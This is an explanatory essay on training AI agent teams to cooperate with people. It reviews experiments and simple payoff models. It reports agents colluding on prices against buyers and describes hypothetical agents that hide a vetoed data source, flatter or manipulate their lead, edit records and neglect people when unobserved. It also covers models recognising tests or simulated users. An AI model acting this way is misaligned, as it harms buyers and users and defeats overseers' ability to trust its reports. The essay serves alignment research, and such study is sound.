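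In another experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a text-based fantasy game. The newer models combined most of their work successfully, though all but one did so largely by having agents keep to their own files. The games were still bad, because they didn't run at a speed suitable for people and their interfaces were very hard to understand. The agents' poor judgement of what makes a good game probably explains much of this, but the experiment shows that a team can coordinate well internally and still produce something people can't use.

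A person who joins a team might also know something that the agents don't. Anthropic tested how groups of four agents handle such knowledge. The facts that all four shared supported the wrong choice, while facts held by individual agents supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Some agents in the groups may have failed to mention what they knew, and others may have ignored what they heard. A person with the decisive fact could make sure it was mentioned, but the agents might still ignore it.

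Anthropic doesn't say whether it trained these models in teams, so the contrast with the July incident can't show what team training does. That contrast does count against the idea that copies of a model will always look after one another. Anthropic's agents also failed to cooperate when they all would have gained from it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment. When they had to share a computing system with limited capacity and couldn't communicate, they overwhelmed it. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117.

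Anthropic argues that language models have absorbed the history of how people learned to cooperate, but not necessarily the dispositions it produced in people. This weakens the imitation explanation for the July incident, since human text alone did not make Anthropic's agents cooperate reliably. But imitation could also explain a fight over a shared machine, because human writing contains plenty of rivalry.

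### Price collusion

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the group. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same product, each with a wholesale cost of 10 and instructions to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices exactly by watching a public list.

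Suppose three sellers agree to charge 13, and buyers still want 100 units. Each seller earns about 100, and the buyers together pay 300 more than they would at a price of 10. For the sellers, this is excellent cooperation, since they all do better than they would by competing. Their gain comes entirely from the buyers, whose losses don't count in any seller's profit.

No group reward is necessary for this, because reciprocity is enough. Call the sellers' combined profit at the agreed price Π, and suppose that n sellers divide it equally. A seller that keeps to the agreement can expect (Π/n) / (1 − δ), where δ is again the probability of another round. A seller that charges slightly less takes nearly all of Π once, but earns nothing afterwards if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping to the agreement therefore pays when

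δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is about 0.67 with three sellers and about 0.88 with eight. Sellers that meet often and can see one another's prices can satisfy this condition without sending a message.

A company that uses one of these agents to sell its products might be very pleased with the results, unless a competition authority intervened. The agent would be cooperating with its owner and the other sellers at the buyers' expense. An agent can therefore score better with the people it works for while treating other people worse.

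## Rewards that make people part of the team

The buyers in the pricing game lost money because the sellers' rewards did not depend on how the buyers fared. Developers can make agents' rewards depend on people by having a person judge the agents' work or by including effects on people in the reward. Most experiments with such rewards have used one agent and one person, so applying the findings to teams requires some extrapolation.

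### A training episode with a person in the lead

In a human-led team, a person sets the goal for a group of AI agents, can veto their actions and judges the result. The agents will learn to work with this lead only if the lead knows something they need. Suppose four agents must write a report on a city's buses. The lead knows that the readers are passengers rather than engineers, and that one set of figures is confidential. The agents have the documents and the tools, but their only instruction is a short request for a report by noon. They can ask the lead questions, but each question takes some of the lead's time. The lead may also change the goal halfway through. A model that simulates a human plays the lead in most episodes, and a real person does in a few.

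Some episodes should also let the agents score higher by going around the lead. Say the lead has vetoed the confidential figures, but the report would look more complete with them. With made-up scores out of 10, the agents' options might be

| | Automatic score for completeness | Lead's rating of the report alone | Lead's rating after reading a record of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the lead and respect the veto | 8 | 8 | 8 |
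| Guess what the lead wants | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Use the figures and hide their source | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The agents would learn to ignore the veto if their reward were an automatic score or a rating from a lead who sees only the report. The reward should therefore be the rating in the last column, which the lead gives after learning what the agents did. If all four agents receive this rating, each also has a reason to stop a teammate from using the figures.

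The agents should learn to ask the lead for help when the lead knows more than they do, and to leave the lead's decisions to the lead. In the July incident, an agent that wanted to email a researcher asked the other agents for permission. Ideally, an agent trained this way would have asked a person instead.

But the agents might learn only to obey whoever is in charge. That would not help a person who joins as an ordinary teammate or who is only affected by the team's work. Developers could guard against this by having an AI agent lead in some episodes, with people in those other positions.

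No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a model in human-led teams and another in AI-only teams, then compared how they work with people. *How to Train a Leader* (2025) trains a language model to lead a team made up entirely of AI agents. The leader learns to use the other agents' correct answers and override their wrong ones, but the other agents don't learn, whereas AI members of a human-led team would have to.

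*A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled test of how an agent's training partner affects its play with people. In the study's video game, two players herd cattle into a circle. One agent trained with copies of itself, and another trained with a program that follows rules derived from how people choose which animal to chase. Both agents had the same reward, network design and amount of practice. Twenty students then played with each agent, and 22 more played with the rule-following program.

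The agent with the human-like training partner moved more like a person than the self-play agent did, and when there were five animals to herd, it also chose targets more like a person. But in the five-animal trials, students who played with it made choices less typical of human pairs than students who played with the rule-following program did (p = .042). Students who played with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either group. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues speculate that the students saw a capable partner and let it choose. The study measured how closely play resembled human play, not how successful it was, and neither player led the other.

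### How much the person's result should count

A simpler signal than the lead's judgement adds the person's result to the team's:

reward = team's total + w × person's result

In the five-agent example, one agent's sacrifice raised the team's expected total by 0.10. If the same act takes 1 point from a person, it changes the reward by 0.10 − w, so it lowers the reward when w exceeds 0.10. In general, an act that gains the team g and takes h from a person lowers the reward when w exceeds g/h.

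This threshold can rise with the size of the team. If the sacrifice helps 49 teammates instead of 4, the team's total rises by 2.35, and the agents still gain by harming the person unless w exceeds 2.35. If the reward uses the team's average instead, the gain stays below 0.05 however many agents there are, and with five agents a w just above 0.02 is enough. In either version, someone has to measure the person's loss in the same units as the team's success, which is easy when the loss is points in a game but much harder when it is a morning's work.

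Counting the person's result can also teach an agent to follow people around for no good reason. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in *Honor of Kings*, a battle game between two teams of five. The researchers started with Wukong, an agent trained in AI-only teams to win. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game, and a high personal score ranked above winning. They then trained agents with a model of a human player as a teammate, adding rewards for that teammate's personal score, share in the action, highlights and collected resources.

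The agents learned to trail the human model for the entire game, and the team won far less often. Being near the player when it succeeded earned them reward, even if it would have succeeded without them. The remedy was to estimate how well the player would do from the same position with the original agents, and to reward only the difference:

human gain = player's expected result after the agent's action − player's expected result with the original agents

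Half the training games included the human model, and the other half used only agents so that they kept their skill at winning. The same 30 players then played 20 matches each, without knowing which agents they had:

| | Original agents | Agents rewarded for human gains |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of players: games won | 52% | 46.7% |
| Top 1% of players: personal score | 8.86 | 10.28 |
| Top 30% of players: games won | 34% | 30% |
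| Top 30% of players: personal score | 7.44 | 9.10 |

The fall in wins could be due to chance in a test this small, but the win rate also fell slightly in simulations of 10,000 games. Players still preferred the new agents. For example, when a player wanted to collect a monster's resources, the original agents competed for them, while the new ones stood aside.

This is the closest thing to a comparison between AI-only training and training that counts people as part of the team. But it changes two things at once, because the new agents both practised with a human model and earned rewards for helping it. The players also couldn't veto anything. The trailing agents had the same practice and the same list of human goals, so at least that failure came from how the reward assigned credit.

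### Ngo's proposals

Ngo expected that making agents' rewards depend on one another's would teach cooperation more easily than redesigning their environment would. He doubted it would be enough, because his proposals are meant to produce agents that want only to carry out someone else's goals, and these agents might still come to want resources for their own sake.

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo suggested placing human instructions in the agents' virtual world, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with what the agents already want, for instance by telling them to abandon food they have gathered. Otherwise obedience and self-interest would lead to the same actions, and training could reinforce either. He thought it might even help to include instructions that people would never want followed in the real world, so that obedience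 would be the only explanation for the reward.

One commenter objected that an agent that cares about survival and resources could learn that obedience is the way to get them. Ngo replied that these motives should be less entrenched if instructions begin 20% of the way through training instead of 99%. He also expected instructions that conflict with these motives to weaken them. But an agent that gives up its food because it would lose more later by disobeying earns the same reward as one that wants to obey, so his reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A second commenter worried about automatic judges. If a program tells agents to jump and scores them by how long they stay off the ground, they may learn to jump off cliffs.

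Ngo's other proposal makes a stronger agent depend on a weaker partner's information. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task it cannot do alone. A worker can do the task but receives only short commands from the planner, and both earn the same reward. Training pairs each worker with many planners and changes the instructions partway through an episode, so the worker always has a reason to keep listening. This is close to the human-led episode, except that an AI agent would usually lead.

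The worker's need for information may not last. Suppose success earns 10 points and asking a question loses 1. If the worker guesses the goal correctly 60% of the time and asking raises this to 95%, a question adds 3.5 points to its expected score, before the 1-point penalty. Once the worker can guess correctly 90% of the time, a question adds only 0.5, which is less than the penalty, so training teaches it to stop asking. Ngo saw a related difficulty: a worker that is cleverer than the planner and sees more may do better by overriding the planner's decisions. He suggested hiding most of the environment from the worker. Developers can do that in a simulation, but an agent that reads a company's files and email may eventually predict its user's wishes well.

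### Assistance games

An agent that isn't sure what a person wants has a reason to find out, provided its reward depends on what the person really wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a common-payoff game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. At each step both players receive

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

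where s is the situation, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not drink it.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, so she loses 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 afterwards.

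A person who knows that an agent is watching has a reason to teach it, even if this means doing the task slightly worse. An agent that interprets everything she does as her best attempt at the task will misunderstand her. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game without assuming that the human is perfectly rational. In their solutions too, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

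The best solution assumes that both players can agree on a joint plan before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. A robot could therefore learn to interpret lessons that real people don't give, which is another instance of the problem of conventions.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training an assistant with models of human players in a version of the building game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint of the house. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, but an assistant can often guess part of the plan from what the human has built so far.

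A standard learning method failed almost completely because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers then separated predicting the goal and the human's next actions from planning with those predictions. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house. With its help, a human model needed 158 block actions instead of 200, and together they completed more of the house than the human model did alone.

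Before finding this solution, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This made the assistant slightly more active, but they warn that such a reward could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building. A group reward that counts only what the agents produce carries the same risk, since the agents may earn more by keeping a person away from work the person could do.

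In a test with people, each participant built the same house once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants. Participants needed fewer actions with Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant than alone (p < 0.05), and they especially liked how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others itself. They rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

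In an assistance game, the agent gains nothing by deceiving its partner, because the reward depends on the actual goal and not on the partner's opinion of the work. This works in Minecraft because the program has the blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose giving a written description of the task to a simulated user and a separate AI judge, but not to the assistant. In programming tasks, the judge could also run tests that the user never sees, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user had missed. Outside such a simulation, no file contains everything a person wants, and the assistant earns no reward for meeting a goal that the description leaves out.

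### The long-run value of a conversation

Chat models often learn from ratings of single replies. This favours an answer that looks complete over a question that would lead to a better answer later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how well the rest of the conversation goes:

reward = E[ task success − cost of the text + judge's rating of engagement ]

The researchers estimate this by continuing the conversation several times with a simulated user, a language model playing a person with a goal. A program or an AI judge scores the final product, and an AI judge rates how engaging the conversation was.

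In one test, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, also removed common words and changed capital letters without asking. The trained model first asked what the user needed, and its final code passed every test. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the original model's reply, but a reward based on looking two or three turns ahead favoured the question.

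The researchers then recruited 201 people online to write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the original model. A third version, which had instructions to ask questions but no extra training, was slower than both. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Another said the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

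The training also carried over to another kind of task. When questions about a text were ambiguous, the trained model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the original. But it became worse at recognising when no clarification was necessary, answering clear questions directly 72% of the time, down from 90%.

The "long-run" reward looked only a few turns ahead, so an assistant that encouraged a bad habit over several months would lose no reward. The engagement rating could also teach an agent to keep someone talking or to please them. The penalty for text works against this, but Wu and colleagues cap it at 1 point, so once a conversation reaches the cap, further text adds no penalty. In a team, the penalty would have to cover everything the person reads from all the agents, because twenty brief messages can take longer to read than one long one.

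### Partners who can never repay

Developers can include partners who cannot repay or punish an agent, but this protects them only if their results count in the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, let

reward = own points + w × partner's points

If the partner always cooperates, cheating earns 5 and cooperating earns 3 + 3w. Cooperation therefore pays when w is greater than 2/3.

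The same weight causes a problem when the partner always defects. Cooperating then earns 5w and defecting earns 1 + w, so the agent keeps cooperating whenever w is above 1/4. Any weight high enough to protect the powerless partner also makes the agent easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues saw this happen to agents rewarded for the two players' combined points (w = 1).

During training, however, the developers know which kind of partner they have provided, so they can count the results of a partner who cannot respond and set the weight w to zero for one who cheats without provocation. The agent then has to learn from a partner's behaviour which kind it has. Partners who sometimes defect by mistake should keep their weight, or the agent will learn to abandon people for honest errors. This design is worth testing with people who differ only in whether they can retaliate.

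Companies may have little reason to do this on their own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course suggests that most customers would choose an assistant that protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first. It also includes the question of why companies would avoid training agents to dislike unequal outcomes unless outsiders pressed them to or their competitors agreed to do the same. A likely answer is that such an agent would sometimes give up part of its user's gain, and the user could switch to a rival that didn't. A rule against cheating people might therefore be easier to sell than a high w, since a customer can want a tough negotiator without wanting it to lie.

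### Written principles

Developers can write down how an agent should behave and have a model judge its actions by that text, instead of assigning points to every outcome. In 2022, Anthropic used a list of principles to train Claude this way, and called the method Constitutional AI. One principle asked for the response that was "as harmless and ethical as possible". In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that this text was written for a chatbot, and asks students to draft statements for agents that deal with people and other agents.

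Useful principles would have to be more specific about those partners, such as "Share information with a person whenever you would share it with an agent in the same position" or "Agents must not settle among themselves a question that a person has the authority to decide". The judge would compare several possible actions and reward the one that best fits the principle. A principle can cover situations that no simulated episode includes, and people can read it and object to it.

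The effect of a written principle still depends on how the judge interprets it. "Be considerate to your teammates" could exclude people if the judge takes "teammates" to mean only the agents on a list. A judge may also share the biases of the agent it trains, particularly if both come from the same model. Developers could check for this by running the label-swap test on the judge. Even a fair judge can reward only the conduct it sees, so an agent might learn to cite the principles while violating them where the judge can't see.

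### The cost of a lead, and the temptation to flatter one

Human judgement is expensive. Wu and colleagues paid people $10 for each conversation, which took 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 100,000 training episodes would cost $1 million and take about 47,000 hours of people's time, and a lead with expert knowledge would charge more. Ngo likewise expected that people could take part directly in only a small minority of training.

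A model of human behavior can replace most of that time, and sometimes it needs little data. Laidlaw and colleagues built theirs from 18 recorded games by five people. Models that only imitated people built houses more slowly than real people did, and models trained only to earn points built them much faster. Combining imitation with planning matched people's pace fairly well. But placing blocks is a narrow task. A model of a manager would also have to reproduce what she overlooks, how she reacts to bad news and when she changes her mind, and the agents would learn to exploit any mistake in it.

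With a real lead, agents can earn a higher rating by improving either the work or the lead's opinion of it. In the bus report example, hiding the source of the figures earned a 9 from a lead who saw only the report and a 1 from a lead who read the record. If the lead reads the record in a random share a of episodes, hiding the source earns 9 − 8a on average. Respecting the veto always earns 8, so it earns more than hiding the source if the lead reads more than one record in eight. If the lead notices the violation in only half the records they read, that threshold doubles to one in four.

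These calculations assume that the agents can't edit the record or make it too hard to read. A team has more opportunities to do this than a single agent, because several agents can repeat the same false account and appear to confirm it. The lead therefore needs some evidence from sources other than the agents, such as system logs or hidden tests.

An agent can also influence what the lead wants, perhaps by praising an easy goal until the lead chooses it. Writing the goal down before the agents talk to the lead would remove the incentive to do this. But people often discover what they want by discussing it, and a reward tied to the original goal would punish agents for helping them do so. A compromise is to let the lead revise the goal and have someone who did not work with the agents review the reasons.

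### Obeying and cooperating

Most of these signals would teach some obedience, and a lead's veto has little effect unless agents obey it. But an obedient agent can be a poor partner, since people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own purposes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers what the person wants can always do better than one that follows orders literally.

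The advantage depends on how well the robot understands the person. Suppose 10 of every 100 orders are mistaken. An obedient robot gets 90 right. A robot that corrects six of the mistakes but wrongly overrides three good orders gets 93 right. If it wrongly overrides nine good orders instead, it gets 87 right. Milli and colleagues study how performance suffers when the robot misunderstands what matters to the person, and suggest that robots should use judgement but err on the side of obedience.

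Ngo's commenters also asked whether an agent should do what people want instead of what they say. Ngo answered that he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction. He still preferred the word "obedience" because an agent that aims to do whatever people want might act before anyone asks it to.

*Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes agents for the game *Honor of Kings* that considered people's suggestions but did not always follow them. People and agents could suggest where teammates should go and what they should do there. Each agent followed the suggestion it estimated would help the team most, for about 20 seconds at a time. If that suggestion came from a person, the agent went to the suggested location but chose its own action there. The researchers argue that following people's commands at random could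 be disastrous for the team.

This seems reasonable if everyone mainly wants to win. But in the later survey for the same game, players cared more about their personal scores than about winning, and the team's reward may not reflect those scores. The agents had also learned to weigh suggestions by playing only with one another. So an agent can take a person's suggestions seriously and still judge them by a goal the person doesn't share.

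Openly disagreeing with an order is often better than obeying it or silently overriding it. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for how robots should respond to unsafe orders, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse while expressing concern, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. People rate each response for qualities such as appropriateness, safety and trust. A reward for literal obedience would favour carrying the crate, but a supervisor who knew the risk would probably prefer the dolly, and could still decline the offer.

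## What would keep cooperation with people stable

Developers who have taught an agent to work well with people will usually train it again, for new tasks or with new teammates. Its cooperation with people is stable if this further training doesn't turn an inclusive policy into a discriminating one.

### When neglecting people pays

A simple made-up model shows what stability depends on. People take part in a share p of the training episodes. In those episodes, an agent that neglects the person gains g, perhaps because it doesn't wait for an answer. Someone catches the neglect with probability c, and the agent then loses L. In all other episodes the two policies act alike. On average, the discriminating policy therefore earns this much more than the inclusive one:

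p × (g − cL)

With g = 0.2 and L = 1, its advantage is

| Chance of catching neglect | People in 10% of episodes | People in 50% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| 0.05 | +0.015 | +0.075 |

Whether training pushes the agent toward or away from neglecting people depends only on g and cL, and the direction changes when c is 0.2. The share of episodes with people, p, affects only how strongly training pushes. If people catch only one case of neglect in twenty, c is 0.05, and adding more episodes with people would make the agent learn to neglect them faster.

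A low p isn't much protection either. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes agents trained on tasks where breaking a restriction could earn more reward, such as sending private data to a service after the user had withdrawn permission. It reports that these violations can become frequent even when such tasks are a minority of the training data. The agents' legitimate work improved at the same time, which could make the problem easy to miss.

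### Evolutionary stability and the secret handshake

Biologists ask a similar question about animals: once nearly all of them behave in a certain way, can a different behaviour spread? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price made the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy widely known. Write E(X, Y) for what strategy X earns against strategy Y. X is stable against a rare newcomer Y if

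- E(X, X) > E(Y, X), or
- E(X, X) = E(Y, X) and E(X, Y) > E(Y, Y)

SIUE's *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. In a population of defectors, a lone cooperator does worse than everyone else, so defection is stable.

In AI-only training, inclusive and discriminating policies earn the same payoff whether they are paired with themselves or with each other, so the inclusive policy meets neither condition for stability. Training favors neither policy, and discriminating agents can become common by chance.

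Newcomers can even displace a stable strategy if they recognise one another. Robson (1989), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed this for games with several stable strategies, some of which give lower payoffs than others. His newcomers send a signal that doesn't itself affect payoffs. They play the usual, inefficient strategy with players who don't send the signal, so they lose nothing, and switch to the better one with each other. Robson called this the secret handshake.

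In a prisoner's dilemma, players who know the handshake cooperate with those who give the signal and defect on the rest. If a share x of the players know the handshake and the others always defect, then under the payoffs used earlier, those who know it average 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x points and the others get 1, so the handshake spreads. A discriminating policy works like a handshake that only AI agents know. It may score even higher, because people often cooperate, and an agent that defects on a cooperative person earns 5 points instead of the 1 it gets when both defect.

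Handshakes can arise without anyone designing them, as they did among some of the practice partners in Overcooked. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) describes strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma produced by evolutionary training. Two of them had learned to defect early as a signal. This lowered their scores at first, but it let them cooperate with copies of themselves and not with other opponents.

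Others can exploit a handshake once they recognise it. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) considers a strategy that cooperates with players carrying its own tag and plays to win against everyone else. It could outcompete players that always defected if it started as more than 20% of the population. But the best reply to it was a strategy that read the tag, defected against players carrying it and cooperated with copies of itself. People might also learn to imitate an agent's signal, but only those who knew the signal would benefit.

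### Hamilton's rule and copies of one model

Evolution can also favour helping without any signal or repayment. Under Hamilton's rule, a costly act of help spreads when

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which is 1 for identical twins, ½ for full siblings and 0 for strangers. An act that costs 1 and gives 3 is worthwhile for a sibling, since ½ × 3 = 1.5, but not for a stranger.

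Copies of a model have the same weights, much as identical twins have the same genes, so their relatedness (r) would be 1. Any behaviour that helps a copy more than it harms the helper would then spread, while a person, with r = 0, would get no help. Agents could come to favour one another this way without any hostility to people.

But the analogy does not hold for gradient training, the usual way of training neural networks. Genes spread because their carriers leave more offspring, whereas gradient training reinforces whatever earned a high reward. It therefore reinforces helping another copy only if the reward includes the benefit to that copy. The agents that Jha and colleagues trained were exact copies, yet they stopped sharing numbers once each had its own reward. In Anthropic's experiments, copies sabotaged one another's work on a shared machine.

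The weight that an agent's reward gives to someone else's result takes the place of relatedness, and developers can give people such a weight too. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperated with a powerless partner if the partner's points counted for more than 2/3 as much as its own. Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold, because the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3.

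Selection and gradient training can also produce different behaviour from the same rewards. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine an environment that rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. An agent that always does the task earns a reward 80% of the time. But if only rewarded agents leave copies, its line dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. Selection therefore favours a line in which 80% of the copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time. When the researchers trained small networks to repeat their own rewarded actions, the networks moved towards always choosing the action that was rewarded more often. An argument that evolution would favour a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that training would.

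Selection still matters among whole models, because companies run many copies of those that customers like and retire the others. In Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, people reward systems that help them but sometimes reward the wrong ones. If s is the probability that they reward a helpful system, and 1 − s the probability that they reward an unhelpful one, selection favours helping people fully when

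(2s − 1) × reward ≥ cost of helping

The first factor plays the role of relatedness. If people are right 90% of the time, the reward has to be at least 1.25 times the cost. At 60% it has to be five times the cost, and at 50% no reward is enough.

### Simulated and real people

Most of the people an agent meets in training will probably be simulated. An agent that can tell them from real people could learn to cooperate with the simulated ones and neglect the real ones. If a training program catches half of all neglect of simulated people, but real people catch only 5% of the neglect they experience, then by the numbers in the table above, the agent does better by behaving this way.

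Agents would have plenty of clues that a user was simulated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones and found that the simulated customers were too wordy, were uniformly polite, and volunteered all the relevant information at the start. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), agents' success on retail customer service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

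An agent may do worse with real people only because it never practised with anyone impatient or vague. More realistic practice should reduce this lack of skill. An agent that discriminates against people, by contrast, would have the skill to cooperate with them but not use it.

It is less clear whether agents would act on these clues. The closest research concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts using the models' internal activity. It scored above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore have some of the information needed to recognise a test, but this doesn't show that they use it, and recognising a test is somewhat different from recognising a simulated person.

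Telling a model that its users are real may not convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being tested. An agent with such doubts could neglect a real person because it believes nobody is there, as the agents did after Wang and colleagues planted that idea in their memories.

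More realistic simulations should help with both problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models in simulated deployments showed signs of suspecting a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The gap was much larger with traditional tests. Developers could also review a random sample of the agents' interactions with real people, so that neglecting a real person is about as risky for an agent as neglecting a simulated one.

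### Later training with AI partners only

A developer might teach an agent to work with people and then spend months training it only with other agents. People are absent, so p is zero and neglecting them brings no reward. But a habit that helps people can still reduce the agent's reward when no people are present. For example, an agent may have learned to pause before a risky step so that a person can object. If the other agents object at once or not at all, most of the pause is wasted time, and training would shorten it. When people return, they may no longer have time to object.

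Brennan and colleagues calculated how long learned conduct would last under harsher conditions. Their idealised learner first encounters a situation n times with people, who always reward it for following a rule. It then encounters the same situation in training that always rewards breaking the rule. The learner remembers every encounter equally and acts on the proportions it has seen:

| Encounters with people | First violation likely after | Breaks the rule half the time after |
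|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 further encounters | 10 |
| 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 1,000 |

If a system has a hundred times as much experience with people, the reversal comes a hundred times later, but the first violation comes less than ten times later. Running many copies makes the first violation come sooner, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of copies.

The protection depends on memory. A learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result reverses after at most seven encounters, however much it learned from people before. The same contrast appeared in small networks trained to predict which action would be rewarded. A network that kept training on stored examples from its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 further encounters per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5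 encounters per situation. Mixing old episodes with people into later training therefore seems a sensible precaution, though these networks are far simpler than language models.

Results for language models are mixed. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained tool-using agents to avoid harmful actions, then trained them to be more helpful. Most of the effect of the safety training remained, even though safer agents tended to be less helpful across the training methods he compared.

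In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) devoted 5% of a model's training to conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and fairness, then trained the model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had the same bad training but no reinforcement learning beforehand. The smaller drop might therefore be an effect of reinforcement learning in general, rather than of rewarding those traits.

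Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) report less encouraging results in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught a model a set of written rules, then rewarded it for breaking some of them. A few of the traits it had learned survived, but it also learned the rewarded misbehaviour. Continuing to reward the model for following the rules in other episodes slowed one kind of misbehaviour and didn't reduce the other. They also cite a study in which a small amount of conflicting training data erased earlier alignment, and another in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly.

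These results suggest that a trained disposition often survives training on something else, but is much less likely to survive training that rewards its opposite. Training with AI partners could be either kind. It is riskier if, for example, the agents work in a space that also holds people's files and finish sooner by overwriting them.

A model that has lost a disposition might relearn it more easily. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models regain earlier alignment faster when they receive the original kind of training again. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a recovery that seemed almost immediate turned out to depend largely on the length of the training responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

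### Slow people and capable agents

A person may take a week to discover that a team of agents ignored her comment. If training calculated the agents' reward an hour after they finished, her discovery cannot affect it, and c is effectively zero. Developers could hold back part of the reward until someone has reviewed the work, or use late complaints in the next round of training.

It may seem easier to raise the penalty. With g = 0.2 and c = 0.05, a penalty above 4 makes open neglect unprofitable. But say the agent can also hide its neglect completely, at a cost of 0.1:

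| Penalty | Gain from open neglect | Gain from hidden neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 5 leads this agent to hide. It would start cooperating only if developers also made hiding reduce its payoff by more than 0.2, for instance by keeping records that the agents can't edit. Lo and Zhao reach a similar conclusion in their model, where penalties that are too weak permit selfish behaviour and ones that are too strong can favour evasion or the appearance of compliance.

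Cooperation becomes harder to keep stable as the gap in ability between agents and people grows. Faster agents lose more by waiting for a person, which raises the gain from neglect (g). People also find it harder to judge what the agents did, which lowers the share of neglect they catch (c). If g rises from 0.2 to 0.6, agents benefit from neglecting people even when people catch half of it. Developers can partly counteract this by not penalizing the team for time it spends waiting, which lowers g even if people get no better at catching neglect.

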